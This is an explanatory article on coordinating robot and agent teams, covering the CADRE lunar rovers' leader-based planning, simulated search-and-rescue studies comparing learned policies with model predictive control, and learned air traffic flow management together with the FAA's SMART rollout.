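CADRE (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration) consists of three rovers and a stationary base station that relays messages to and from Earth. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments for CADRE in the Moon's Reiner Gamma region.

In the first experiment, operators on Earth send only the boundary of an area. The team divides the unexplored part into one section per rover, and each rover drives toward the edge of what it has already seen in its section. The rovers regularly send their maps to a leader, which merges them and redraws the sections as the unknown area shrinks. In the second experiment, the rovers drive in formation and jointly map what lies below the surface with ground-penetrating radar. They have to keep set distances from each other or the radar data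 will be poor.

Time and heat limit both experiments. A hardware timer, which the autonomy software does not control, shuts down all four agents at 25 and 55 minutes past the hour, so each working period lasts at most 25 minutes. Around lunar noon, a rover can drive for only a few minutes before its processor exceeds its 65 °C limit.

One agent at a time, the leader, plans for the whole team. Every ten seconds, the agents run an algorithm that selects one of them as the "appointer", which then chooses as leader the agent furthest from its temperature and power limits. To avoid constant changes, a leader stays in place unless its condition has changed a lot. A backup agent, the "designated survivor", holds a copy of the leader's information. Rabideau and colleagues say that if the leader fails, the team loses at most ten seconds before planning starts again.

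The agents share information through a database that favours availability over consistency, so each agent can keep using its own copy instead of waiting for all the copies to match. Every ten seconds, the agents send the leader and the backup whatever information the planner needs but can't work out itself. Only the leader plans, so differences between the copies can't produce rival plans, but they can produce a worse plan if the leader's information is out of date.

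The planner checks its plan once a second. When it needs a new one, it drops every task it has not yet sent to a rover, reads the latest state of the team, and adds tasks in order of priority. It places each task as close as possible to its preferred time and rejects any that would break a limit, such as a minimum battery charge. Its models of heat and power are rough, so it replans often to correct their errors. It sends each task to the assigned rover about five seconds before the task is due to start.

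Each rover has a local controller that monitors only that rover's condition but can delay a task or declare it failed. Suppose driving requires at least 20% charge, and the leader's latest reading for rover B is 30%. If B has since dropped to 19%, the leader may still tell it to drive, but B's controller will block the drive.

Joint tasks are harder because a rover can't tell by itself that a teammate has stopped. For a formation drive, the leader gives each rover a corridor and a schedule for passing through it. If B meets an unexpected rock and can't stay in its corridor, this happens:

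1. B's controller fails the task and reports this to the leader.
2. The leader sends the other two rovers a message to abort.
3. They stop, and the leader plans a new route for all three.

The abort message contains nothing but a task number, which gives it a better chance of getting through on a bad link. If it is delayed anyway, the other rovers may carry on for a while without coordination. Rabideau and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suspect that no design can avoid it when messages arrive late. (If a link can lose any message, coordination is impossible to guarantee, a result called the coordinated attack problem.)

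A change of leader also needs care, because two planners giving orders at once could be worse than having no planner. The old leader stops issuing tasks as soon as it learns of the change. The controllers drop any tasks they have not started and finish or clean up the rest. The new leader waits until every participating controller confirms that it is ready.

CADRE's team coordination is planned, and none of it is learned. Its designers call the approach "centralized-planning, distributed-execution". The name resembles centralised training with decentralised execution, but CADRE's central step is planning, which takes place on the Moon during the mission. The team therefore needs a working link to its leader.

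### Why CADRE has a leader

The closest comparison in space is Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy, a NASA project on the Starling satellites in Earth orbit, which also coordinate without learning. The satellites exchange information until they all have the same picture of the situation, which engineers call a shared world model. Each satellite then solves the same optimisation problem for the whole group and carries out its own part of the answer. The satellites don't need a leader because they all compute the same plan from the same inputs.

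This depends on the inputs being identical. Radio links between satellites in low Earth orbit are fairly predictable, so a well-designed system should give all the satellites the same information. On the Moon, rocks can block the signal and disturbed soil can affect it in ways that are hard to predict. If rover A missed an update about an obstacle, A and B could each compute a sensible team plan that assigns the same patch of ground to the other, and neither would explore it. Rabideau and colleagues wanted to avoid such errors, which are hard to diagnose from Earth. With a leader, a lost update can still make the plan worse, but there is only one plan. They also say that their design needs less communication than a shared world model or an auction in which rovers bid for tasks.

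They do not compare CADRE with a learned policy. They list ways to coordinate a team, including leaders, auctions, shared world models and simple local rules, and note that few of these had been tested well enough for a space mission. Planners do have a record in space. The Perseverance rover on Mars has used one since 2023 to schedule its own activities, although it has no team to coordinate. A learned policy might cope better when the rovers cannot reach their leader, but its developers would have to show that it also respects limits on heat and power, which CADRE's planner and controllers check explicitly.

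### Tests on Earth

The developers started with simulations in which they made tasks go wrong on purpose. They ran each of six tasks normally and then with the faults marked here, and checked that the planner and the controllers responded properly:

| Task | Starts late | Runs late | Ends early | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronise data | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Plan for the team | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Drive in formation | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
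| Explore | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Stop driving | ✓ | | | |
| Sleep | ✓ | | | |

These 16 faults exposed several bugs in how the developers had defined the tasks. The empty cells for stopping are the most worrying. Rabideau and colleagues did not expect a stop command to fail, so they did not simulate that case, but a rover that keeps driving when it should stop is dangerous. The hardware timer would shut it down, but possibly not for another 25 minutes.

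The developers next ran the complete flight software on computers of the type the rovers use, connected by cable. They then drove three development models outdoors at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, sometimes at night, over ground that ranged from nearly clear to cluttered with rocks and craters. The rovers explored areas from 6 by 6 metres to 22 by 13 metres and drove in formation to goals 6 to 20 metres away. When one rover could not stay in its corridor, the others stopped as intended. The developers also changed which rover led at different stages of the experiments.

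The rovers that will fly had to stay in a cleanroom, where they stood still for the longest tests. These ran continuous cycles of waking and sleeping for more than nine hours, with all four agents and the real temperature and battery sensors that the outdoor models lacked. The system reacted correctly to sudden drops in battery charge, temperature spikes and agents that went into safe mode.

The outdoor tests had realistic driving but lacked the full set of sensors, which was tested only in a cleanroom without the terrain. This is a reasonable way to protect expensive hardware, but the complete team will not drive over terrain with all its sensors until it reaches the Moon. Rabideau and colleagues show that the system can handle these situations, but they give no success rates, so it is unclear how often it would fail.

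### When CADRE will fly

CADRE will travel on IM-3, the third lunar lander from Intuitive Machines. Rabideau and colleagues expected the mission to fly in 2025 or 2026. In September 2026, Kanjumba wrote that it was still planned for late 2026, with about two weeks of mapping after the landing.

The date has since slipped again. *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (Jspace News, 14 November 2026) reported that NASA's schedule listed IM-3 for early 2027. Intuitive Machines blamed higher costs on delays and on the need to align the mission with Altus-1, a satellite it is building for lunar orbit. Its chief executive mentioned a March or April launch for the satellite, but it is unclear whether he also meant the lander.

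## What does learning add to search-and-rescue robot teams?

A rescue team has to divide up unknown ground, as CADRE's rovers do, but it also has to find people there and get them out. The work has four main parts, and learning is more common in some than in others:

- Exploring. The usual planned method sends a robot to a frontier, the edge between ground it has mapped and ground it hasn't. Many recent studies train a policy to choose the next move instead.
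- Finding victims. Trained image-recognition networks commonly pick people out of camera pictures. Most of the simulations below skip this step and count a victim as found once a robot has a clear view from close enough.
- Allocating robots. Planners and auctions usually decide which robot goes where. Learned allocation is mostly confined to simulation.
- Keeping contact with operators. This has mainly depended on radio relays and control screens, though researchers have begun to use language models to interpret spoken instructions.

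### The Subterranean Challenge

The best-known field test of such teams is the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It ended in September 2021 in a former limestone mine in Louisville, Kentucky. Teams sent ground robots and drones through courses that resembled tunnels, underground city spaces and caves. The robots looked for objects such as backpacks, phones and heated mannequins representing survivors. A team scored a point for reporting the right type of object within 5 metres of its true position. In the hour-long final run, CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 each scored 23 out of 40, and CERBERUS won on a tiebreak.

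In the leading teams, planning software and a person coordinated the robots. Each robot mapped its surroundings and planned its own route to unexplored space, and CSIRO's robots also divided tasks by bidding for them. Learning helped individual robots. Neural networks recognised objects in images, and CERBERUS's four-legged robots walked using a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

The rules allowed only one human supervisor per team to direct the robots during a run. That person could send a robot to a promising passage, take over when one got stuck, and check possible finds before reporting them. Rock and concrete blocked radio signals, so robots dropped relays along the way and often had to explore out of contact, then come back into range to deliver their findings. If a robot fell or got stuck before it got back, the team could lose both the robot and its findings.

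### One robot, five controllers

Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026) compared learning and planning directly in *PA-SaR*, though only in simulation. They tested five ways to control a single robot on 250 maps that the learned policy had not trained on. Each map is a 20-by-20 grid of cells with rooms, wide corridors, six stationary victims and two fires that can spread. Some rooms have dangerous ground, where the robot may slip into a neighbouring cell. The robot sees up to three cells away and has 500 steps to find everyone.

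The learned policy receives the robot's knowledge as a stack of eleven maps:

- four maps show obstacles, dangerous ground, victims and robots;
- four show which cells are safe, flammable, burning or burnt;
- one shows how fresh and reliable the information about each cell is;
- one marks the cells the robot has already seen;
- the last gives the distance to the nearest unexplored area.

The policy then chooses whether to wait or move in one of four directions. Dimša and colleagues trained it with PPO. On 50 test maps, a policy that received only its last four observations found all six victims in 12% of runs, compared with 50% for one with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps.

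The alternative is model predictive control (MPC). At every step, the planner predicts and scores the results of all 625 possible sequences of four actions. The score is higher for seeing new cells, improving the robot's information and ending near unexplored ground, and lower for standing in danger. The robot then carries out only the first action of the best sequence. A more cautious version, tube MPC, also rejects any position from which a one-cell slip could put the robot into a fire or a victim.

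The study also combines learning with planning through a safety filter, a separate component that checks the policy's proposed action. It works as follows:

1. The policy proposes a move.
2. The filter checks that the destination is on the map and, as far as the robot knows, free of obstacles, victims and fire. The danger level of the ground must be below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It applies the victim, fire and danger tests to every open neighbouring cell too, in case the robot slips.
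4. If the move passes, the robot makes it. Otherwise, tube MPC chooses the action, and the robot waits if tube MPC has no acceptable plan.

In a second combined version, tube MPC takes over permanently if the robot goes 40 steps without seeing a new cell. These were the average results:

| Controller | Victims found | Map covered | Runs with all six found | Collisions per run | Harm events per run | Time per decision |
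|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 95% | 79% | 94% | 0.2 | 6.5 | 274 ms |
| Tube MPC | 63% | 57% | 36% | 0 | 11.9 | 129 ms |
| Learned policy | 77% | 69% | 43% | 117.7 | 175.8 | 12 ms |
| Learned policy with filter | 71% | 64% | 30% | 0 | 12.0 | 40 ms |
| Filter and permanent takeover | 72% | 64% | 40% | 0 | 12.1 | 53 ms |

Ordinary MPC found the most victims and caused the least harm, but the learned policy was about 23 times faster. That speed could matter for a fast drone with a small computer, though much less for a ground robot that takes a second or more to cross a cell.

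The harm figures add collisions to a random count of exposures to dangerous ground, which grows with every step spent there. MPC's total is low partly because it finished early, since a run ends when the robot has found everyone. The zeros in the table cover only obstacles and victims, because the program did not count moves into burning cells in this experiment.

With the filter, the robot had no recorded collisions but completed fewer searches. One likely reason is that the simulator gives dangerous ground a level of 0.6 or 1, both above the filter's limit. The learned policy therefore cannot take the robot into a dangerous room once it has seen the danger, even if a victim is inside. Tube MPC can, because it penalizes dangerous ground instead of forbidding it.

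The filter replaced about 37% of the policy's proposals. With permanent takeover, tube MPC supplied about 65% of all commands, so this version is mostly a planner. It still found 9 percentage points more of the victims than tube MPC alone and decided more than twice as fast. The difference in completed searches, 40% against 36%, was not statistically significant.

### What a collision costs

The learned policy's collisions are easier to understand from its reward. The robot earned 10 points for each victim it found and another 50 for finding the last one. It lost 0.005 points per step, 0.1 for hitting an obstacle and 1 for hitting a victim. It also received points for covering the map. If all 117.7 collisions in an average run were with walls, they would cost about 12 points, little more than the reward for one victim. (The published total does not separate walls from people.)

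Suppose the robot can squeeze past a victim, with a 30% chance of hitting them, or take a detour of 40 extra steps. The detour loses 0.2 points and the shortcut loses 0.3 on average, so the robot should take the detour. If the detour adds 80 steps, it loses 0.4 points, and the robot should risk hitting the victim.

Suppose time is running out and only the shortcut leads to another victim. Finding that victim earns 10 points and hitting someone loses 1, so under this scoring the robot should take the shortcut even if it is certain to hit someone on the way. If the penalty were 50 points, a 30% risk would mean an expected loss of 15, and the robot should stay back, but the second victim might then die. The size of the penalty therefore determines how much risk to one person the robot should accept for the chance of reaching another.

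Large penalties can also make a robot useless. When Dimša and colleagues directly penalised exposure to fire and dangerous ground in an earlier version of the reward, the robot became inactive. They dropped those penalties and rewarded exploration more strongly. As a result, the final policy had no direct incentive to avoid dangerous ground, which caused about 58 of its harm events per run. The MPC planner did penalise dangerous ground, so the two controllers optimised slightly different objectives.

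A filter blocks any move that would cause a collision, whatever the reward, so designers don't have to choose a penalty for collisions. But it can block too much, as the dangerous rooms show.

### A planner that adjusts its caution

The five-controller test left out what may be the best planner for narrow and dangerous places. Dimša and colleagues tested it separately on 500 larger maps, with 12 victims and corridors as narrow as one cell. Unlike tube MPC, this adaptive version leaves room for a slip only where it expects that the robot might slip. It estimates the chance of slipping as:

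p = (danger − confidence)², or 0 if confidence is at least as high as danger

For a cell with a danger level of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.2, the estimated chance of slipping is 0.16, so the planner keeps the robot away from anything it could slip into. Once further observation raises the confidence above 0.6, the estimate falls to zero and the planner lets the robot through. This reflects an assumption in the simulator that a robot is less likely to slip on ground it has observed well. On real rubble, a robot might still slide off a loose slab that it sees clearly.

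| Planner | Found all victims | Found all victims without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| MPC | 97.2% | 50.2% |
| Tube MPC | 35.0% | 34.4% |
| Adaptive tube MPC | 81.6% | 81.2% |

Ordinary MPC finished almost every search but collided with something or moved into fire in nearly half of the runs. Its excellent safety record in the five-controller test therefore probably depended on the wide corridors and their safe ground. The adaptive planner was the best compromise, but it relied on accurate sensing. It hit an obstacle or a victim in nine of 250 further runs with large errors in the danger readings.

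No learned policy ran on these maps. Dimša and colleagues did train policies with short memories on maps of different sizes, and the share of runs in which the robots found everyone fell from 14% on maps of 20 by 20 cells to zero on maps of 30 by 30. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not repeat the test with the better recurrent policy.

### Dividing the search among several robots

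If four robots each have 625 possible movement sequences, there are about 150 billion combinations, too many for a planner to check at every step. Learned policies avoid this calculation during the mission, but a planner can also avoid it by using an auction to assign destinations and letting each robot plan its own movements.

The team experiments in *PA-SaR* do the latter and involve no learning. Software called the supervisor receives every robot's scans, merges them into one map and lists places to explore. It then scores each pairing of a robot with a task:

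score = value of the task × the robot's suitability − distance − overlap penalty

Exploring is worth 100 points and rescuing a victim 10,000, so rescue normally comes first. The overlap penalty keeps robots apart. An exploration target 5 cells from another robot's target loses about 184 points, while one 20 cells away loses about 9. The supervisor assigns the best robot-task pair if it can find a route, then repeats this with the remaining robots and tasks.

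Dimša and colleagues compared three teams of four robots on 216 maps of 60 by 60 cells. Each map had 20 victims, and the teams had 300 steps:

| Team | Found every surviving victim | Average steps to see 90% of the map |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 50.5% | 201 |
| Shared map | 75.9% | 153 |
| Shared map and auction | 91.7% | 151 |

The averages include only runs that reached 90%. Sharing a map made the search faster, and the auction made it more thorough. The auction also reduced collisions between robots to one per mission, from about 16 without sharing. These are large gains from fairly simple coordination, and a learned team would have to improve on them to justify its extra uncertainty. However, the supervisor receives scans after every step, and robots in the Subterranean Challenge could not rely on such frequent communication.

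In another test, the team with the supervisor explored faster but rescued fewer victims, an average of 2.21 out of ten compared with 2.83 for the team without it. Only one of the four robots could guide victims to an exit, and only victims that this robot had seen itself could become rescue tasks, so the other robots' discoveries did not directly lead to rescues.

A further test modelled whether victims trusted a robot enough to follow it. With four robots, 3.08 of ten victims got out when the robots adapted to each victim's movements, and 2.34 when the robots always led the way. A curve Dimša and colleagues fitted to their results gives about 1.9 with no robots, since victims can also walk out by themselves. A study that reports only how many victims the robots found can therefore make a robot team look much more useful than it would be.

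### Teams that learn to cooperate

Other researchers do train whole teams. Liu, Feng and Zhang (2025), in *PILOC*, trained agents with MAPPO to find six people who move at random. Two agents search a 60-by-60 map for up to 250 steps and merge their maps when they are within radio range. They also leave virtual scent marks inspired by ants' chemical trails, but these marks steer agents away from places a teammate has already searched. Each visit adds one unit of scent to a cell, up to ten, and 2% of the scent fades at every step.

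PILOC's agents found everyone in 95.6% of 250 test runs. Agents trained independently with PPO succeeded in 87.2%, and a rule-based frontier method in only 18.4%. Without map sharing or scent, PILOC succeeded in 81.6% of runs. Adding scent alone raised this to 91.2%, and adding map sharing alone raised it to 88.8%. With four agents, PILOC succeeded in every run.

The scent marks would be difficult to reproduce in a real building. In the simulator, an agent can read nearby marks even when it is out of radio contact with the teammate that left them. Real robots would have to leave physical markers or share the information by radio, which the scent is supposed to replace.

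PILOC also relies on planning. If an agent has returned to its current position more than three times in the last ten steps, a standard route planner takes over and sends it to the nearest unexplored cell or, if the whole map is explored, to a place no agent has seen for a long time. This last rule is very useful when people move. A plain frontier method has no rule for rechecking explored areas, which may explain part of its poor result. Liu and colleagues do not report how it performs with the same rule.

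*Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination* (Seraj, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) studies teams in which some robots can see a fire but can't put it out. The robots that put it out can't see it, so they depend entirely on messages. Each type of robot learns its own way to turn what it knows into a short string of ones and zeros, and to interpret the strings it receives from each other type. Only robots close to each other can exchange messages.

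These networks needed fewer steps to complete the tasks than four other learned communication methods. In a hunting task, Seraj and colleagues trained a team of three on a 5-by-5 grid, then continued training with a team of five on a 10-by-10 grid. The larger team reached good performance after about 3 million training samples, compared with 15 million when trained from scratch. This could save a lot of computing time for a rescue service that often changes the make-up of its team. But Seraj and colleagues did not compare the networks with a planner, which could send the position of a fire to the nearest robot able to extinguish it.

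Ravanbakhsh and Moradi add a human operator to a team of two drones and two ground robots. The operator might ask the team to search near a collapsed factory and avoid a chemical spill to the north. A language model turns the request into priorities, a high-level policy chooses a strategy such as scouting or searching for victims, and lower-level policies move the robots. The four robots share observations through a common store, so they need at least occasional contact.

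In Ravanbakhsh and Moradi's simulation, the team given language instructions rescued 88–92% of victims, compared with 65–70% for a similar learned team without language and 55–62% for a simpler one. Much of this advantage could come from the information in the instructions, since a team told where a spill is should do better however its robots are controlled. They also list a comparison with a language model that plans for the whole team without reinforcement learning, but give no separate results for it.

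The team also follows its operator less reliably than these figures suggest. It adjusted promptly to about 70–72% of the operator's corrections and stayed out of marked hazard zones in only a little over 70% of episodes. An operator who warns of a chemical spill would expect the robots to avoid it every time.

| Study | Team size | Communication | Compared with | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
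| Liu and colleagues | 2, and up to 5 in a scaling test | Maps within radio range, plus virtual scent | Three learned methods and a frontier rule | No |
| Seraj and colleagues | 3, 5 or 10 | Short messages within a limited range | Learned methods only | Three robots in a demonstration |
| Ravanbakhsh and Moradi | 4 | Shared store, at least occasional contact | Learned methods only | No |

The demonstration took place on the Robotarium, a laboratory testbed for small robots that researchers can use remotely. Two robots scouted and one put out a simulated fire. The demonstration showed that real robots can follow the learned movements on a flat laboratory floor, but it did not test them in smoke or on rubble or stairs.

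### Has learning beaten a well-tuned planner?

In these studies, learning has not yet beaten well-tuned planning under equal conditions. The five-controller comparison came closest to equal conditions because both methods used the same maps and sensors. The planner found 95% of victims, compared with 77% for the learned policy. However, besides the penalty for dangerous ground, the planner had a built-in model of how fire spreads. The model was inaccurate, as it assumed a 30% chance at each step that fire would spread to a flammable neighbour, when the true chance was 3%. Tube MPC assumed that fire would always spread, which may have made it too cautious and worsened the results of the learned policies that used it as a backup.

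The result may not hold for every learned policy either. More training or a better network might close the gap, and Dimša and colleagues did not measure how much the result varies between training runs. They also tested learning with only one robot, so their comparison can't show whether learning helps robots cooperate.

PILOC is the strongest evidence for learned teams, because its agents did far better than the frontier rule even without communication. A harder test would compare a learned team with the auction team, equipped with adaptive tube MPC and a rule for rechecking areas already searched. Both teams would need the same sensors, radio limits and operator instructions, and the researchers should count the people who get out alive as well as those the robots find.

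## How is learning used to manage the flow of air traffic?

Controllers divide airspace into sectors, and each sector has a capacity, the number of aircraft its controllers can safely handle at once. Airports have capacities too, which depend on their runways and the weather. When demand exceeds capacity, traffic managers have to delay, reroute or space out flights, and decide whose flights lose time and burn extra fuel.

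Researchers have trained teams of agents to manage air traffic flow in simulation. The FAA has put an AI-based planning system called SMART into service, but public descriptions do not show that it uses multiagent learning.

### Sharing out a delay

Suppose a sector has room for 10 flights. Agent A wants to send 8 flights into it and agent B wants to send 6. The penalty is the square of the number of flights over capacity, plus one for each flight an agent holds back. If neither agent holds back any flights, the sector is 4 over capacity and the penalty is 4² = 16. If A holds back 2, the sector is 2 over capacity and the penalty is 2² + 2 = 6. The team reward is the negative of the penalty, so it rises from −16 to −6.

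A's difference reward also rises by 10, from −16 if it holds no flights to −6 if it holds 2. The rise is the same because, without A, only B's 6 flights would enter the sector and the penalty would be 0, whatever A had planned. A local reward that counted only A's own delays would fall by 2 instead, so A would learn to send all 8 flights.

These are the costs of some other choices:

| Flights A holds | Flights B holds | Flights in the sector | Cost |
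|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Holding four of A's flights brings the same penalty as holding two from each agent, so this reward doesn't encourage the agents to share the delay. If A and B were airlines, they would care how the delay was divided. The designer could instead penalize the square of the number of flights each agent holds, which would make the total penalty 16 if A holds all four and 8 if each agent holds two.

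The last row shows what can happen if both agents learn to correct the same excess at the same time. Together they hold eight flights, and the sector has four empty places.

Real flights also pass through several sectors, so relieving one can overload another. Rădulescu and colleagues studied a similar problem on a small road network with three paths from start to finish. A driver on the longest path adds traffic to both of the others, because that path shares a road with each. Difference rewards captured these links better than grouping resources, which had done well in the beach problem, where the sections were independent.

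### Agents at fixed points in the airspace

Tumer and Agogino's *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (2007) describes the best-known experiments on learned flow management. They used FACET, a NASA simulator that predicts how flights will move through US airspace and how many will be in each sector. The FAA and the aviation industry also use FACET.

The obvious choice would have been to make every aircraft an agent. Tumer and Agogino instead placed the agents at fixes, the geographical points that flight plans use to describe a route. They had several reasons:

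- US airspace had more than 40,000 flights to manage, which would mean a huge number of agents. With fixes, the designer can choose how many agents to use, and can add some around a developing storm.
- A fix stays in one place, so it is easier to collect data there and connect an agent's actions with their results.
- Flight plans already run through fixes, so an agent there can influence the traffic.
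- Controllers could use the agents as an aid within their existing procedures.

Each agent set the "miles in trail", the distance that aircraft had to keep from each other as they approached its fix. At 480 knots, 48 aircraft an hour pass a fix if they are 10 nautical miles apart, and 24 if the agent doubles the distance. When few aircraft are coming, the setting makes little difference because they are already far apart.

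The agents learned by repeating these steps:

1. Each agent chooses a spacing.
2. FACET simulates the flights and counts the aircraft in each sector over time.
3. The program calculates a team reward that penalises both delay and congestion. The congestion penalty grows steeply once a sector is over capacity.
4. Each agent updates its estimate of how good its chosen spacing is.

The difference reward was harder to calculate than in the two-agent example, because there is no simple formula for how one agent's spacing changes the number of aircraft in every sector. The program could rerun FACET with each agent's spacing in turn set to a default value. But with 20 agents, every learning step would take 21 simulations, one with the spacings the agents chose and one for each agent's default.

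Tumer and Agogino therefore also estimated the missing sector counts from earlier runs. Suppose a sector now has 14 aircraft. In earlier runs it had an average of 13 when the agent used its current spacing, and 11 when it used the default. The estimate for the default is 14 − 13 + 11 = 12 aircraft, which the program can put into the formula for the team reward without running another simulation. This assumes that the agents' effects on a sector add up, which is not always true. Still, Rădulescu and colleagues cite air traffic as a field in which difference rewards improved learning even though designers had to estimate them.

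In the best cases, agents with these individual rewards reduced congestion by 45% compared with agents that learned from the team reward, and by 67% compared with Monte Carlo estimation, which tries random settings and keeps the best. Tumer and Agogino say the industry was using Monte Carlo estimation, but it is a weaker baseline than an optimiser designed for the problem. The experiments are good evidence that the choice of reward matters in air traffic, but they don't show that learning outperforms optimisation.

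### Aircraft that avoid climate hotspots

More recent European work instead treated every aircraft as an agent. In 2024, Baneshi, Cerezo Magaña and colleagues looked for routes that avoid areas where contrails, nitrogen oxides and other emissions besides carbon dioxide have an especially large effect on the climate (*Aircraft Trajectory Planning for Climate Hotspot Avoidance Considering Air Traffic Complexity*). If each flight avoids these hotspots on its own, the traffic may become harder for controllers to manage.

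All the aircraft share one policy, which Baneshi and colleagues trained with MAPPO. Each aircraft observes its own planned route, nearby traffic and the centres of the hotspots. It can raise or lower its speed by 0.03 Mach and its altitude by 2,000 feet, or leave them unchanged. Any change applies to the whole route.

The team reward measures how much the aircraft reduce traffic complexity, a score for how hard the traffic is to manage. The program divides the airspace into cells and looks for pairs of aircraft that are in the same cell at the same time. It compares them in three ways: whether they are in different phases of flight, such as climbing and cruising; whether their headings differ by more than 20 degrees; and whether their speeds differ by more than 35 knots. Each difference adds:

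2κ² / (Tᵢ + Tₖ)

Here Tᵢ and Tₖ are the times the two aircraft spend in the cell, and κ is the time they are there together. If each spends 10 minutes in the cell and they overlap for 6, each difference adds 72/20 = 3.6. Two cruising aircraft that cross at different speeds therefore add 7.2.

This score does not measure capacity, because fourteen aircraft cruising in parallel at the same speed would add nothing to it, even in a sector that can hold only ten.

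Avoiding hotspots is a constraint on each aircraft. During training, the program maximises:

reward − λ × (hotspot cost − allowed cost)

An aircraft's hotspot cost is 10 each time it flies into a hotspot, and the allowed cost is 0. The number λ sets how heavily this cost counts during training. The program raises λ as long as aircraft keep entering hotspots, which discourages entry more and more strongly. The designer therefore sets a limit and doesn't have to guess the right penalty, which was a problem with the rescue robots. But the limit only guides training, and the finished policy can still break it.

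The traffic came from about 6,000 flights over Europe during four hours on 20 December 2018. Baneshi and colleagues took one-hour samples from areas of 500 by 500 nautical miles, each with 90 to 120 flights. They compared their method with two policies that each had only one of the goals. These were the average changes from the original routes over 100 test samples:

| Policy | Hotspot violations | Traffic complexity |
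|---|---|---|
| Reduces complexity only | −33.3% | −46.9% |
| Avoids hotspots only | −98.1% | +12.3% |
| Reduces complexity, with hotspots as a constraint | −84.2% | −49.9% |

The combined policy avoided most hotspots and made the traffic much less complex, but about 16% of the original violations remained, although the limit was zero. It scored slightly better on complexity than the policy trained only on complexity, probably because of chance differences in training, since adding a constraint should not make that goal easier to reach.

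The hotspots were fictitious and fairly easy to avoid, because each was only 1,000 feet high and a single altitude change of 2,000 feet was enough to leave it. Baneshi and colleagues acknowledge that a dense group of hotspots would leave less room to manage traffic. They set no limit on extra fuel or flight time, so it's unclear whether an airline would accept the new routes. They also didn't compare the policy with a conventional optimiser, so it's unclear whether learning was the best way to find those routes.

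### The FAA's SMART system

SMART stands for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories. In June 2026, the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract that covers SMART, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* explains that the contract also covers a larger platform, Flow Management Data and Services, which will replace the FAA's ageing traffic flow software. SMART is an addition to that platform.

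The FAA launched SMART on 21 September 2026 for three airports near Washington, D.C.: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and the number of controllers on duty. It predicts where traffic will exceed capacity and recommends different routes and departure times. Shepardson reported in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* that SMART would initially have a narrower use, helping to reschedule flights that airlines had cancelled because of bad weather.

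People decide whether to follow its recommendations. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, this is the process:

1. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and send recommendations to the agency's command centre in Virginia.
2. The command centre passes them on to the air traffic facilities concerned.
3. Local managers accept or reject them.

Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

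It is not clear what kind of AI SMART uses. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, mentions "AI" but no learning method. Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, describes it as predictive AI and machine learning, not generative AI. Official labels are not much help, because Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it essentially "dumb AI" in October but later said it "uses super intelligence". SMART could work without multiagent learning, for example by combining a trained forecasting model with an ordinary optimiser.

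### Results and objections since the launch

The FAA expanded SMART to all 22 of its en-route control centres on 10 November. According to the agency's first figures, reported by AVweb, 180 flights had taken a different route with SMART's help, or three to four a day since the launch. On average, each of them saved 10 minutes and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. The figures don't show how many recommendations managers rejected or how the FAA worked out what would have happened without SMART.

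Reports of individual flights also differ. The Dallas Morning News' *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport* describes a cargo flight from Tampa to Dallas that arrived 12 minutes early. Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* reports that a flight between the same cities saved 42 minutes. The reports may describe different flights or measure the saving differently.

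The FAA mainly argues that SMART can prevent congestion with small changes before flights depart. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford complained in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that none of the agency's facilities had a unified view of the whole national airspace. Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, stressed in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that SMART does not automate air traffic control. He compared it to a tool that lets a chess player see four or five moves ahead.

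In WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, the controllers' union, NATCA, said it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and so couldn't judge its effect on controllers. Dave Riley, a retired controller, doubted that SMART would do much about the staff shortage. He was less worried about safety, because controllers still separate the aircraft.

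The FAA was hearing from some airlines and other operators it works with that it was moving too fast, according to Steve Fulton, an FAA adviser quoted in Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*. On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to pause the system. In their letter, published by the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they complained that they had seen no safety evaluation and that some frontline workers had received a few days' notice or none.

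Officials told Davis that they had tested SMART in phases and trained employees before expanding it nationwide. But the lawmakers had asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART would have to meet before the expansion. SMART went nationwide 50 days after its launch, and the FAA's announcement did not address their questions about testing and training. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 24 November that House Democrats were still asking for these details.

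Another group of 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. They worried that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination usually refers to generative AI inventing plausible facts. If SMART only makes predictions, it is more likely to produce an inaccurate forecast, which could be just as dangerous if managers trusted it.

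### How a flow error becomes a safety problem

A bad flow decision can give controllers more traffic than they can safely handle, though it does not by itself put two aircraft on a collision course. A sector with 10 aircraft has 45 pairs that could come into conflict, while one with 14 has 91. Many of those pairs will be far apart, but the controller has much more to monitor.

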